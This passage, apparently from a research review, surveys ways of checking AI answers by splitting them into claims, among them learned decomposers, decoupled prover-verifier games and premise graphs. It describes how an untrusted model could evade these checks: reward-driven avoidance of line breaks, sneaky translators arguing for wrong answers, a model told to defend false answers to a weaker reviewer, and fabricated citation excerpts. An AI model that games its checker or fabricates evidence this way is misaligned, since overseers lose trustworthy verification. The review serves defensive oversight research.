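The aggregation rule may be part of the reason. For whole answers, Magomere and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the claim scores and accepted the answer if it exceeded 0.5. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to low scores, but a long answer can still pass with a false claim. If the checker gives one false claim 0.05 and seven true ones 0.95, the mean is 0.29 and the answer fails. With 29 true claims, which is about the length of the Copilot answers, the mean is 0.59 and the answer passes. Rejecting an answer for any failed claim would prevent this, but it would also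 reject many long true answers.

### What an outside decomposer can't fix

Even an honest decomposer works on text that the answering model wrote. Wanner and colleagues measured how often source sentences supported the claims extracted from them. With FActScore's decomposer, the rate was over 99 per cent for several models' biographies but about 91 per cent for those by StableLM, a small open model. Some of the texts were refusals, such as an apology for having no information, and a decomposer that must extract facts from an apology may well invent them. These errors were unintended, but they show that the answering model's text affects how well the decomposer does.

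The author also decides how far apart to place related statements. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources". It is advice, which can't be true or false, under the heading "Steps businesses should take", but a factual claim under "Steps the company has taken". If the list is long, the heading may be missing from Claimify's input, and Claimify could mistake a false claim for advice and drop it. Attaching the heading to every item before extraction prevents this.

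In answers with citations, the answering model may also supply the evidence. VetScore checks each claim against the excerpts the model quotes, so a false claim with an invented excerpt would pass. Kartáč and colleagues compared the excerpts with the cited sources and used a language model to classify those that didn't match. Over 14 per cent of the excerpts from Mistral Small 4 were at least partly fabricated, compared with well under 1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple text search finds most of the genuine excerpts, leaving far fewer to inspect.

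The decomposer also has to understand what it is splitting. Suppose a mathematical answer claims that an error bound holds "uniformly in n", meaning that one constant works for every n. A decomposer that treats "uniformly" as a stylistic choice may write "the bound holds for every n", which allows a different constant for each n. The weaker claim may be true when the original is false. Restoring the word and checking again would show the difference, but the checker would have to know that the word matters. It may not, because people want to split answers precisely when the answering model knows more than they do.

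A decomposer can lose the relations between sentences even when it interprets each sentence correctly, as the shuffled stories in MontageLie showed. Magomere and colleagues have their decomposer list causal, temporal and other relations before it extracts claims, which makes the claims more likely to keep them. But it works on one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side, and they acknowledge that this can lose relations that run through a whole document.

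### Training the decomposer on the checker's verdicts

A decomposer can also learn from the checker which splits work well. Magomere and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate splits by a much larger model. They then rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that met a quality checklist, and for helping the checker reach the right verdict. The checker gives each claim a probability of being supported, and a geometric mean combines these into p̄. The reward for the verdict is

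1 − (p̄ − ℓ)²,

where ℓ is 1 if the sentence is really supported and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a sentence gives a bridge's opening date correctly and its cost wrongly. If the decomposer separates the two claims, the checker might give them 0.9 and 0.1, so p̄ is 0.3 and the reward is 0.91. If the decomposer leaves the sentence whole, the checker might give it 0.6, for a reward of 0.64. The decomposer therefore earns more by exposing the error. If the reward were p̄ itself, leaving the sentence whole would earn more, and training would teach the decomposer to get false sentences accepted.

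Rewarding correct verdicts avoids that incentive, but the decomposer still adapts to one particular checker. Trained with only the rewards for format and verdicts, it scored higher than the untrained model on biographies like those in its training data (72.7 against 67.5). On more general questions it scored lower (64.9 against 68.6) and produced about a third fewer claims. Magomere and colleagues conclude that this kind of training favours coarse splits. The reward formula may contribute, since a false claim at 0.1 among nine true ones at 0.9 raises p̄ to 0.72 and lowers the reward to 0.48, less than the 0.64 for leaving a doubtful sentence whole.

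The checklist and the imitation of a larger model largely corrected this. The fully trained decomposer gave the best average F1 over the six sets, 71.8 per cent, slightly ahead of a 405-billion-parameter model that was only prompted. But it still scored a little below its untrained version on the general questions.

DyDecomp, which was rewarded for the checker's confidence, hardly split anything. On the Copilot answers, the checker then accepted 94 per cent of the supported ones but rejected only 8 per cent of the unsupported ones. A checker can be confident and wrong, particularly about a long passage that is mostly true. Magomere and colleagues made this problem obvious by measuring accuracy separately on supported and unsupported answers.

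Swapping the checker also shows how much of the improvement comes from the decomposer. When Magomere and colleagues paired their decomposer with a checker it hadn't trained with, it beat the untrained version on four of the six sets and lost on two. On multi-sentence passages from ChatGPT, balanced accuracy was 66 per cent with the new checker and 82 per cent with the original.

### One model solves, another rewrites

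A separate model can also rewrite the whole solution in a form that is easier to check. This addresses the tradeoff between accuracy and ease of checking that Kirchner and colleagues found in their prover-verifier game. Their prover solved about 60 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained only for correct answers solved about 80 per cent. They called the difference the legibility tax.

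Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two jobs to different models:

1. They train a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, only to get the right answer.
2. A translator receives the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution step by step. In its faithful role it must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role it is told the correct answer and must argue for a different one.
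3. A smaller verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, reads the problem and the rewritten solution and learns to predict whether the final answer is correct.
4. Training alternates between translator and verifier for eight rounds. In each round the verifier also trains on solutions from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget old tricks.

The translator receives a fixed penalty if its final answer doesn't fit its role, however convincing the solution is. Otherwise its reward depends on the verifier's score. The faithful translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 per cent of 1,024 test problems. The solver alone was right on 57.0 per cent of them, and the solver and translator together on 56.9 per cent. Kim and Lee's version of the older game, in which one model does both jobs, scored only 22.3 per cent. They suggest that this model may also have done worse because it had no room to reason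 before writing its solution, so the separation alone may not explain the whole gap.

Kim and Lee also analyze the game's equilibrium when the verifier commits to its judgments first and the translators then respond as well as they can. They prove that the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and that the verifier accepts its correct solutions and gives no credit to any incorrect one. If the verifier did credit an incorrect solution, the sneaky translator would use it and the verifier would lose. The theorem assumes that the sneaky translator finds any weakness in the verifier, which eight rounds of training don't guarantee. The faithful translator must also argue for the solver's answer when that answer is wrong, so only the verifier can stop a wrong solution from being accepted.

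The penalty protects only the final answer. The prompt tells the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't test whether it does. For example, in one of Kim and Lee's samples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives the 42 and the 126, then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition.

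The sneaky translator's solution from the same round also gives the 42 and the 126, but states the answer as 126. Every listed piece is true in both solutions. They differ only in how the pieces lead to the answer, and neither solution shows that step. A checker can tell them apart by rereading the question and doing the sum. To catch altered reasoning more generally, a checker could match the solver's steps with the translator's in both directions, which here would show that the solver's addition is missing from the rewritten version. Kim and Lee found that the solutions became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but they didn't test whether people could check them more reliably.

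Kim and Lee's accuracy figures come close to comparing a model's own presentation of its answer with another model's, but the two systems solved the problems separately and so gave different answers. Wanner and colleagues, Metropolitansky and Larson, and Magomere and colleagues used the same texts for every decomposer, but none of them included the answering model's own split. Kim and Lee's models could be used to make that comparison. The solver and the translator would each split the same finished solutions, some with planted errors, and the same verifier would judge both versions. Repeating the test after training the solver to get its splits accepted would show how much a separate decomposer protects against a solver that has learned to exploit its control over the split.

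## What changes when the checker sets the form or makes the cuts?

However the checker splits an answer, the pieces can't include a fact the answer omits, such as the monitor on the invoice. A required form field that asks for the fact can bring it out, and so can the right question during the review.

### Cutting by a fixed rule

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) used a fixed split to train a model to summarise novels. The model summarises each stretch of a book and then summarises the summaries. The method is a form of amplification, except that nobody chooses a new split for each task. A person can judge the summary of one stretch without reading the whole book. However, the summary of chapter 2 may drop a detail that only matters in chapter 30, and every summary built from it will lack that detail. A reader can find such losses by searching the early chapters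 for names and events from the last one.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "vertical" method in which a program cuts a proof into chunks of at most *k* lines and a language model reviews each chunk separately. Every reviewer sees the problem and the whole proof but looks for errors only in its own chunk. The proof fails if any reviewer reports an error. With *k* set to 6, a 24-line proof gets four reviews. These reviewers can look up what a symbol meant ten lines earlier, which Ought's judges could not do because they saw single steps with no surrounding text.

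The benefit of vertical review varied between sets of problems. When the chunks were small enough, it beat a single review of the whole, even though the reviewers together went through the proof only once. Huang and colleagues got their best results for the computing used with a "progressive" version, which reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. A proof that fails one round doesn't go on to the next, so three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 reviews.

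| Reviewer | Method | Score | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One review of the whole proof | 0.78 | 2,976 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve reviews of the whole proof | 0.87 | 35,676 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to three rounds | 0.85 | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B | One review of the whole proof | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Qwen3-30B | Twelve reviews of the whole proof | 0.77 | 40,667 |
| Qwen3-30B | Progressive, up to three rounds | 0.79 | 11,680 |

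The score is high only if the method both accepts sound proofs and rejects flawed ones. The cost gives less weight to text the reviewers read than to text they write, because reading is cheaper. With GPT-5-mini, the progressive method cost 2.4 times as much as a single review and gained seven of the nine points that twelve reviews gained. The method both repeats the review and narrows it, so the two effects can't be separated from the table. But it did about as well as twelve full reviews while using at most seven, most of which covered only part of the proof. This suggests that reviewing parts of a proof more closely helps more than repeating the full review.

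Because one objection is enough to reject a proof, a reviewer that often finds errors that aren't there will reject many correct proofs. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that a benchmark had marked as correct and their method had rejected. Of GPT-5's 20 rejections, nine pointed to a serious error that the benchmark's graders had missed, nine to a minor slip, and two to no real error. Thirteen of Qwen3-30B's 15 rejections were baseless. These are the team's judgments of its own method. On one of the team's three test sets, GPT-5 had also produced the labels using the progressive method, so a high score there partly measures how consistent the method is with itself.

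The instructions to reviewers also leave a gap. A reviewer of the whole proof gets five questions, including whether the solution derives the conclusion the problem asks for. A chunk reviewer gets only three, about calculations, the use of theorems and unjustified assumptions. So in purely vertical review, no reviewer is asked to check the glue claim. A proof that handles positive and negative integers correctly but forgets zero could pass every chunk review. The progressive version is better protected because its first round asks all five questions about the whole proof.

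### The author's line breaks

If *k* is 6 and the author writes a page-long argument as a single line, the whole page becomes one chunk. Cheng and colleagues trained models that learned to avoid line breaks because doing so raised their reward. A cutting rule can also fail when the author follows the instructions exactly.

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated an earlier study of how much a model's possible answers disagree at each step of its reasoning. The study didn't involve reviewing proofs, but Cochran still needed a rule for finding the steps. The prompt told each model to put every step on its own line, and the program cut the text at every blank line. Cochran excluded problems in which fewer than two steps yielded an answer.

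On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the blank-line rule excluded none of a DeepSeek model's answers and 14 per cent of Mistral 7B's. Mistral had followed the instruction literally, starting each step on a new line without leaving a blank line between steps. Cochran traced 100 of Mistral's answers and found that the 14 excluded by the rule would all have had at least two steps if the program had cut at every line break. The rule also cut the remaining answers into coarse pieces. Mistral's typical answer had two pieces under the blank-line rule and eight under the line-break rule, while the Qwen model's had seven and 25.

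The program also allowed at most eight pieces and put everything left over in the last one. On a harder set of problems, about half of Qwen's answers would have had eight or more pieces without this limit. The longest would have had 55, so its last piece would have combined 48 of them.

Nobody was trying to mislead Cochran, but an author could produce the same result on purpose. The checker can guard against this by cutting at a fixed number of words instead of lines, and by counting the pieces. If an answer yields only one piece, it hasn't been reviewed step by step, and the checker should cut it again by another rule before accepting it.

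### How large a piece should be

A cut after every sixth line can fall in the middle of a calculation. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the person who sets up the review choose the size of the pieces to suit the text. For arithmetic or formal proofs, a piece can be a single statement. For ordinary prose, it is a block, such as a paragraph, that forms a complete logical unit. A language model checks each piece after the pieces it depends on, and the review stops at the first failure. Fang and colleagues report that choosing the size this way worked better than reviewing the whole text or splitting it by other methods. But whoever writes the text decides where its paragraphs end, so paragraph-sized blocks give the writer more control over the cuts than a fixed rule does.

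Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, start with large blocks and cut more finely only where two neighbouring blocks don't fit together. They test each block twice, first against the problem and the text before it, then as a basis for the next block.

Suppose a shop sold goods for 1,000 pounds that had cost it 700, and an answer contains two blocks:

1. The shop made 30 per cent.
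2. So goods that cost 2,000 pounds will sell for 2,600.

The first block passes when the reviewer looks only at what comes before it, since 300 is 30 per cent of 1,000. The next block, however, takes 30 per cent of the cost instead of the selling price. If the shop keeps 30 per cent of the selling price, the goods will sell for about 2,857 pounds. The reviewer can find the flaw by asking whether the first block, read in the way the sales figures support, justifies the second. Splitting both blocks into smaller statements ("30 per cent of the selling price", "30 per cent of the cost") then shows where the meaning changed. If the mismatch disappears after the split, the blocks were just too coarse. A block may also rest on something earlier than the block just before it, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove an error.

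However well a solution is divided, the reviewer still has to check each piece. In one case from *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. The reviewing model repeated the solution's reasoning instead of recalculating, and accepted it. Zhou and colleagues found signs of the verdict in the model's internal state at the blank line before it began to write about a step. Shifting that state made the reviewer stricter. Shifting it by the same amount everywhere caught more errors but also led the reviewer to reject more correct solutions.

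One solution is to first estimate whether the whole answer is probably correct, then make the reviewer more lenient if so and stricter if not. This did better than a fixed shift in leniency. But an untrusted author could exploit it, because a wrong answer that looks right as a whole would get the more lenient review. A test on fluent solutions with planted errors would show how often this happens.

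A small piece doesn't guarantee a good check either. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that pieces in the same range of sizes can be checked by a language model's opinion or against objective evidence. For example, a checker can judge that 420 pounds is a plausible price for a desk, or it can look up the price on the invoice.

### Forms with required fields

A form makes the author write down facts that it would rather leave out. Suppose a model claims that a bus company's rota gives every driver at least 11 hours' rest between shifts. The checker hands it this form:

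- **Definition (already filled in).** Rest runs from returning one bus to the depot until collecting the next.
- **Drivers.** How many are on the staff list, and how many does this answer cover?
- **Shortest rest.** For each driver, give the length and the two rota entries that show it.
- **Exceptions.** Name any driver not covered, with the reason.

Suppose the company has 14 drivers, and the two relief drivers get only nine hours. Without the form, the model could give correct figures for the other 12 and leave those two out. With the form, the model has to either report 14 drivers and account for all of them, or write a smaller number that the checker can compare with the staff list.

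Fixing the definition of a gap in advance also stops the answering model from choosing whichever definition suits its answer. For example, a driver finishes her route at 22:00, returns the bus at 22:30 and collects the next one at 9:15. Her gap is 11 hours and 15 minutes from the end of the route, but only 10 hours and 45 minutes from the return. A model that could choose its own definition might measure from the end of the route whenever the gap is tight. The checker catches this by recalculating a few of the shortest gaps from the depot's records.

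A form can miss problems that its fields don't cover. If some drivers also work for a second depot with its own rota, every entry can be true and the drivers may still get too little rest. Before using the form, the checker can try to complete it truthfully for a rota known to break the rule. If that works, a field is missing. The conference organiser in the work by Zhang and colleagues has a similar list. Every session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and sessions that share a speaker or room must not overlap. A schedule that leaves out half the talks could meet these requirements and have no clashes, so an organiser who wants a usable schedule should also require every accepted talk to appear in it.

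A sound argument may not fit the form. For example, the company's software might block any shift that starts less than 11 hours after the driver's last one ended. One test of that rule would support the claim for every driver, including on next month's rota. But nobody has written that rota yet, so an honest model can't fill in its shortest rest, and the checker would reject a true claim because the form was incomplete. The checker could keep a second form for such arguments, with fields for the rule's text, the result of a test and any way of overriding the rule.

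Requiring a model to name its premises raises the same difficulty. Some methods make the model write each step in a fixed format that lists the statements the step depends on, so that a reviewer needs to see only those. Fang and colleagues argue that this is unreliable in loosely structured prose, and prefer to show the reviewer everything verified so far. An honest model then doesn't have to use a format it may fill in badly, but the reviewer can overlook a premise that a step should have named, as with the German politician.

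The model can also fill a field with uninformative text, such as "confirmed in line with company procedures" under "shortest rest". A program that tests only the form will accept this, as with the invented rule in GANDR, so each field should point to a record that the checker can open and compare. Zhang and colleagues' organiser does this by comparing the cited entries with the originals.

Huang and colleagues give their reviewers a set of questions that serves as a form for the checker. The instructions tell the reviewer to accept a proof whose only faults are minor and easy to fix. Even so, nine of GPT-5's 20 rejections of proofs marked as correct concerned minor faults, which shows that a written rule about what counts as serious leaves room for interpretation. The experiment had no version without the questions, so it can't show whether they helped.

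### Questions chosen during the review

The designer of a form has to anticipate the flaw, while a reviewer who asks questions can respond to the language model's answers. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person reviews one fixed claim by questioning a language model for a limited number of rounds. Suppose the schedule lists Lee as keynote speaker from 10:00 to 10:30 and as a panellist from 10:15 to 10:45. The organiser asks whether Lee can attend both sessions, the language model has to cite the two entries, and the organiser compares them. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule.

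Accepting it is harder, since a random draw from *J* requirements may expose a conflict with a chance of only 1/*J*. Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error. If the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability at least *c*, a false schedule passes a round with probability at most

*p* = 1 − *c*/*J*.

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by *p* after every passed check. A failed check ends the review. For a 5 per cent limit on false acceptance, the organiser accepts once the score reaches 20, and rejects if the rounds run out first. The model offers two guarantees:

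- **False claims.** The organiser accepts a false claim with probability at most 5 per cent, even if the model adapts each reply to everything that has happened so far. A false schedule's score can't rise on average, because whatever it gains by passing is offset by the chance of falling to zero. A score that starts at 1 and never rises on average reaches 20 at most one time in twenty.
- **True claims.** If the model answers adequately with probability at least *a* in each round, and *K* passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least (*a* × *c*) to the power *K*.

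Neither guarantee assumes that the rounds are independent. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a *c* of 0.9, *p* is 0.991, and the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. Zhang and colleagues use this case, with a limit of 20 rounds, as an example of a review that can't work. A 10 per cent chance of error in each round would also leave almost no guarantee for true claims after 332 rounds. Checking all 100 requirements twice would take 200 checks and leave a false schedule at most a 1 per cent chance of passing.

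The organiser may want to follow up on entries that look suspicious. The model's replies can steer these follow-ups towards harmless entries, so they add nothing to the guarantee by themselves. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix them with random draws from the full list. If half the questions are random draws, the review needs about twice as many passed checks as it would with random draws alone, though a good follow-up may find a conflict much sooner.

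The model could also cite the correct records in a confusing order, which could make the organiser misread them. The value of *c* has to hold in that case too. The organiser can reduce the risk by copying the two entries into their own layout before comparing the times.

### Several small checks or one large one

Zhang and colleagues' main example of a review that does work concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a model claims that A × B = C. The reviewer can do the whole multiplication, or use Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. For example, the correct product might be

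| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 |

and the model's C might have 51 in place of 50. The random column decides which columns of C the reviewer adds up. Choosing neither column, or only the first, misses the error. Choosing the second column, or both, exposes it. The check therefore catches the error half the time, and for any wrong product it does so at least half the time. The reviewer never has to work out A × B, because multiplying the random column by B and then the result by A takes much less work when the tables are large.

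| Review with the same total effort | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets of at most 5 per cent and at least 90 per cent. The full multiplication would catch any error if the reviewer did it perfectly, but in this example the reviewer gets it right only 93.8 per cent of the time. The small checks are easier, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the reviewer gets each one right about 99 per cent of the time.

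Several small checks work better than one large check only if each is easier by enough to make up for getting less effort and adding another chance to reject a true claim. If a better layout, for instance, halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, its figures would be 3.4 and 96.6 per cent, and it would also meet both targets. These loads are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured in people. Each small check also needs a good chance of exposing an error, which a draw from 100 scheduling requirements doesn't have.

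### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues' simulations had no human participants. A second language model played the reviewer, without a list of requirements or a running score. The answering model supplied its own subclaims, and the reviewer either challenged whichever part seemed weakest or accepted the answer straight away. The table shows how often the reviewer accepted the first answer unchanged. The questions come from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder.

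| Questions | Answering model and reviewer | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

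On the harder questions, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of the false answers and 25 per cent of the true ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was right.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and had it argue for wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When Sonnet also knew the reviewer was a smaller model and was told to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither test used the harder questions, on which Haiku had accepted nearly a third of the honest mistakes.

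Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A reviewer that chooses its own questions can avoid the flawed part even if the author does nothing to steer it away. Recording which subclaims the reviewer never questioned would reveal these gaps, and a stronger reviewer could then check them.

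## Can the model propose the split while the checker keeps control?

The answering model usually knows best how its own argument fits together, which makes it the natural choice to propose the split, but it may be dishonest. The checker can let the model propose a split, then test the split itself as well as the pieces. Lean's kernel already does this for formal proofs. For ordinary prose, the checker can make the model write out the glue claim (that the pieces together imply the answer), require every step to name its premises, rebuild the answer from the pieces alone, have a second party split the answer independently, and fix the definitions before challenging any piece.

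A made-up argument shows what each test can find. A museum asks whether its new gallery can open on 1 June, and a model says yes:

- Root: the gallery can open on 1 June.
  - Piece: the building work finishes on 13 May.
  - Piece: installing the exhibits takes two weeks.
  - Piece: training the guards takes two weeks.

All three pieces are true, and two weeks after 13 May is 27 May, which leaves a few days to spare. But the guards have to train in the gallery with the exhibits in place, so their training can't start until 27 May and the gallery can't open before 10 June. The flaw is in the join, the point in the tree where pieces combine into the claim above them. Every join has a glue claim, and nobody has written this one down.

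### Writing out the glue claim

If the checker asks why the three pieces are enough, the model has to state its hidden assumption as another piece, something like "installation and training can both start on 13 May, and nothing else needs doing before the opening". The checker can compare this with the museum's training plan and see that it is false.

This requires one extra check for each join, and honest authors have to spell out things that seem too obvious to mention. A dishonest model can also evade the requirement by writing a glue claim that only repeats the root, such as "together, these show that the gallery will be ready in time". The checker can refuse any glue claim that adds no information and ask instead for a dated timetable, which must show when the training starts.

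### Naming the premises of every step

The model can also list the earlier steps and outside facts that each step uses, and the checker then tests the step against those alone. In the gallery argument, the step "everything will be ready by 27 May" is based on the three pieces, which don't establish that date because none of them concerns whether the guards can train during the installation. A strict checker sends the step back, but a generous one fills the gap without noticing.

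Premise links turn a list of steps into a dependency graph, and a program can test parts of that graph before anyone judges the content. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) took 112 short texts whose argument structure people had already marked up and planted one defect at a time, such as a link to a step that doesn't exist or a circle of claims that support each other. A circle can hide a flaw because each step looks fine when compared with the step that supports it.

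A program finds all such defects in about a millisecond. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a language model, caught at least 93 per cent of each kind in all three attempts, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs. It changed its verdict on about 6 per cent of the correct graphs when it saw the same input again. These graphs had at most ten nodes, and Bąba and Chudziak cite work in which models do worse on larger ones. No program can decide exactly whether a link in ordinary prose is logically sound, so checking those links still needs a judge.

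Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether linking each step of a solution to its premises helps a language model find errors. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The model reads a finished solution and identifies the premises of each step. It then checks each step on its own for miscalculations, and together with its premises for faulty logic. Finally, a program marks every step that depends on a wrong one, even if the step is correct on its own.

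The table shows the results on incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems.

| Model and what it sees | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Steps resting on a wrong step caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

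The largest gains are in the last column, where following the links replaces a judgement that the models made badly. But models reject more correct steps when given only the premises, and the increase is larger for smaller models. On fully correct solutions to these problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama accepted 92 per cent of the steps when given everything and 65 per cent when given only the premises.

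Part of that loss probably comes from missing premises, because a true step can't pass without a premise it needs. An extra premise does less harm. Mukherjee and colleagues single out three larger models that found 89 to 98 per cent of the premises, while a 7-billion-parameter model found 60 to 73 per cent. The models did worse when asked separately about every pair of steps, of which a 20-step solution has 190, and they tended to mark indirect premises as direct ones. Another model produced the reference labels, and when two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they disagreed with five of the error labels and four of the premise labels.

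Wang and colleagues found less benefit. They ran the premise method on 400 solutions with four models and compared the results with published scores for a single reading of the whole solution. The premise method found the first wrong step more often with two models (58 against 46 per cent, and 69 against 66) and less often with the other two (78 against 81, and 64 against 69). With one model, it accepted 75 per cent of correct solutions, against 93 per cent for the single reading.

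Fang and colleagues' method, which shows the reviewer everything verified so far, accepted 93 to 97 per cent of the correct solutions and found the first error in 68 to 80 per cent of the wrong ones. It also uses a dependency graph and accepts a step only if its premises and the inference from them have passed. So the graph seems useful even when hiding the rest of the text from the reviewer is not. On medical reasoning, no method in Wang and colleagues' comparison found the first error more than 45 per cent of the time.

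In these experiments, the checking side worked out the premises for each step. An untrusted model that names its own premises has little to gain by leaving one out, because the step then fails. It could instead name a false outside fact, such as "museum guards can train anywhere", so the checker has to verify every outside fact as a separate piece. It could also list every earlier step as a premise each time, which gives the checker more to read. Removing the premises one at a time shows which ones the step needs.

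### Tracing claims through intermediate texts

Premise links are more trustworthy when a program records them as the work happens. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses such records to check answers that models build in stages, for example by summarising chapters and then summarising the summaries. Its graph links each text to the texts the model received as input when writing it. The model can't misreport these links, although a link doesn't prove that the model used the input.

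VeriTrail starts with a claim in the final text and looks for sentences in that text's direct inputs that support or contradict it. It then moves to the inputs of the texts where it found evidence, and so on back to the source. Several texts can support a claim together even if none does alone. For example, if the claim is that a company bought two startups in 2020 to expand into healthcare, one text may mention the first purchase, another the second, and a third the healthcare strategy.

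The trail also shows where an error entered. Suppose the final summary of a novel says that the captain drowns. The same claim appears in the summaries of part two and chapter 12, but in the chapter itself he only goes missing. The model therefore introduced the error when it summarized the chapter.

If one search finds no support for a claim, the claim may be false, or the search may have missed a supporting sentence. The setting *q* is the number of searches in a row that must fail before searching stops. Metropolitansky and Larson tested this setting on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles.

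| Method | Books: unsupported claims caught | Books: supported claims accepted | News: unsupported claims caught | News: supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one failure | 87% | 83% | 90% | 76% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three | 71% | 96% | 56% | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the whole source | 31% | 90% | 70% | 45% |

The two VeriTrail settings trade false passes against false rejections. Stopping after one failure suits a checker who most wants to avoid false passes, but it rejects nearly a quarter of the supported claims about the news. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably read a whole book better.

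VeriTrail checks only the claims in the final text, so finding an event that a chapter summary left out still requires searching the source, as it does with OpenAI's book summaries.

### Rebuilding the answer from the pieces

In this test, someone who hasn't seen the original answer writes a new one from the question and the pieces, and the checker compares the two. If the new answer lacks something in the original, the pieces may not cover it, so the comparison tests whether the pieces cover the whole answer as well as whether they combine correctly.

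For the gallery, one person might run installation and training side by side and get 27 May, while another runs them in sequence and gets 10 June. If ten attempts produce both dates, the pieces don't determine the answer. If everyone assumes that the tasks overlap, the test misses the flaw. A capable model may also fill a gap from its own knowledge, so it could supply a sum that a separate rewriter had dropped from a solver's solution. The checker can test for this by removing a piece that the answer needs. If the rebuilt answer stays the same, it didn't come from the pieces.

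Each attempt requires an additional answer, which is short, and the comparison. Rebuilt answers differ in harmless ways, so a strict comparison will reject true answers over wording.

### A second, independent split

A second party can split the same answer without seeing the first split. If it works only from the model's text, it will probably produce the same three durations and miss the flaw. It may list the tasks in order, with training after installation, and reach 10 June if it works from the question and the museum's documents instead. The checker then has two dates to reconcile and knows which tasks to ask about.

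Two sound arguments can divide a question differently, so a difference between splits isn't a warning sign. The checker should compare claims that both splits have to make, such as the date when the guards finish training. Having a second party split the text again roughly doubles the work of splitting, and having it work from the question takes about as much work as answering the question again. If the second party can answer reliably, the museum may not need the first model.

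Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot. The checker can look for this by planting a gap in a sound argument and seeing whether the second splitter finds it, but planted errors seem to be easier to find than natural ones. Mukherjee and colleagues report that, with premise links, GPT-4o classified about 87 per cent of steps correctly in school mathematics solutions with a planted error, but only 65 per cent in solutions where the error was a model's own.

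### Fixing definitions first

Before challenging any piece, the checker can make the model define its terms. Here, the model might define "open" to mean that the public can enter with an ordinary ticket. This definition doesn't expose the flaw in the gallery argument, because no word changes its meaning. It would help, as cross-examination would, if the model later defended its date by extending "open" to include a donor preview, which doesn't need trained guards.

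A definition can still be vague enough to allow both meanings, as in "open means ready for visitors". The checker can then ask whether a borderline case, such as the donors' preview, counts as open.

Bąba and Chudziak show that a model can enter invalid labels when nobody fixes the allowed values. They had a model add details to argument graphs. Three fields had a fixed list of allowed values, and the model never went outside those lists in 576 statements and 385 arguments. A fourth field, for the type of argument, had only an informal instruction to use a standard classification. The model entered labels from outside that classification in 27 arguments, across 24 of the 112 graphs. The program had no list to check these labels against, and the reviewing model had no criterion for judging them.

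Writing definitions takes little work for a short answer, but the checker has to guess which words will matter. A long answer may contain hundreds of candidate words.

### The same tests on a true answer

Now suppose the guards can train in another room, so the two tasks can overlap and the gallery really can open on 1 June. The model's argument would be word for word the same.

| Test | Training has to wait (answer false) | Training can overlap (answer true) |
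|---|---|---|
| Written glue claim | Caught, if the checker looks at the training plan | Passes |
| Named premises | Step sent back | Step sent back |
| Rebuilt answer | Flagged, if some attempts give 10 June | Flagged, if some attempts give 10 June |
| Second split, from the answer's text | Missed | Passes |
| Second split, from the museum's documents | Caught | Passes |
| Fixed definitions | Missed | Passes |

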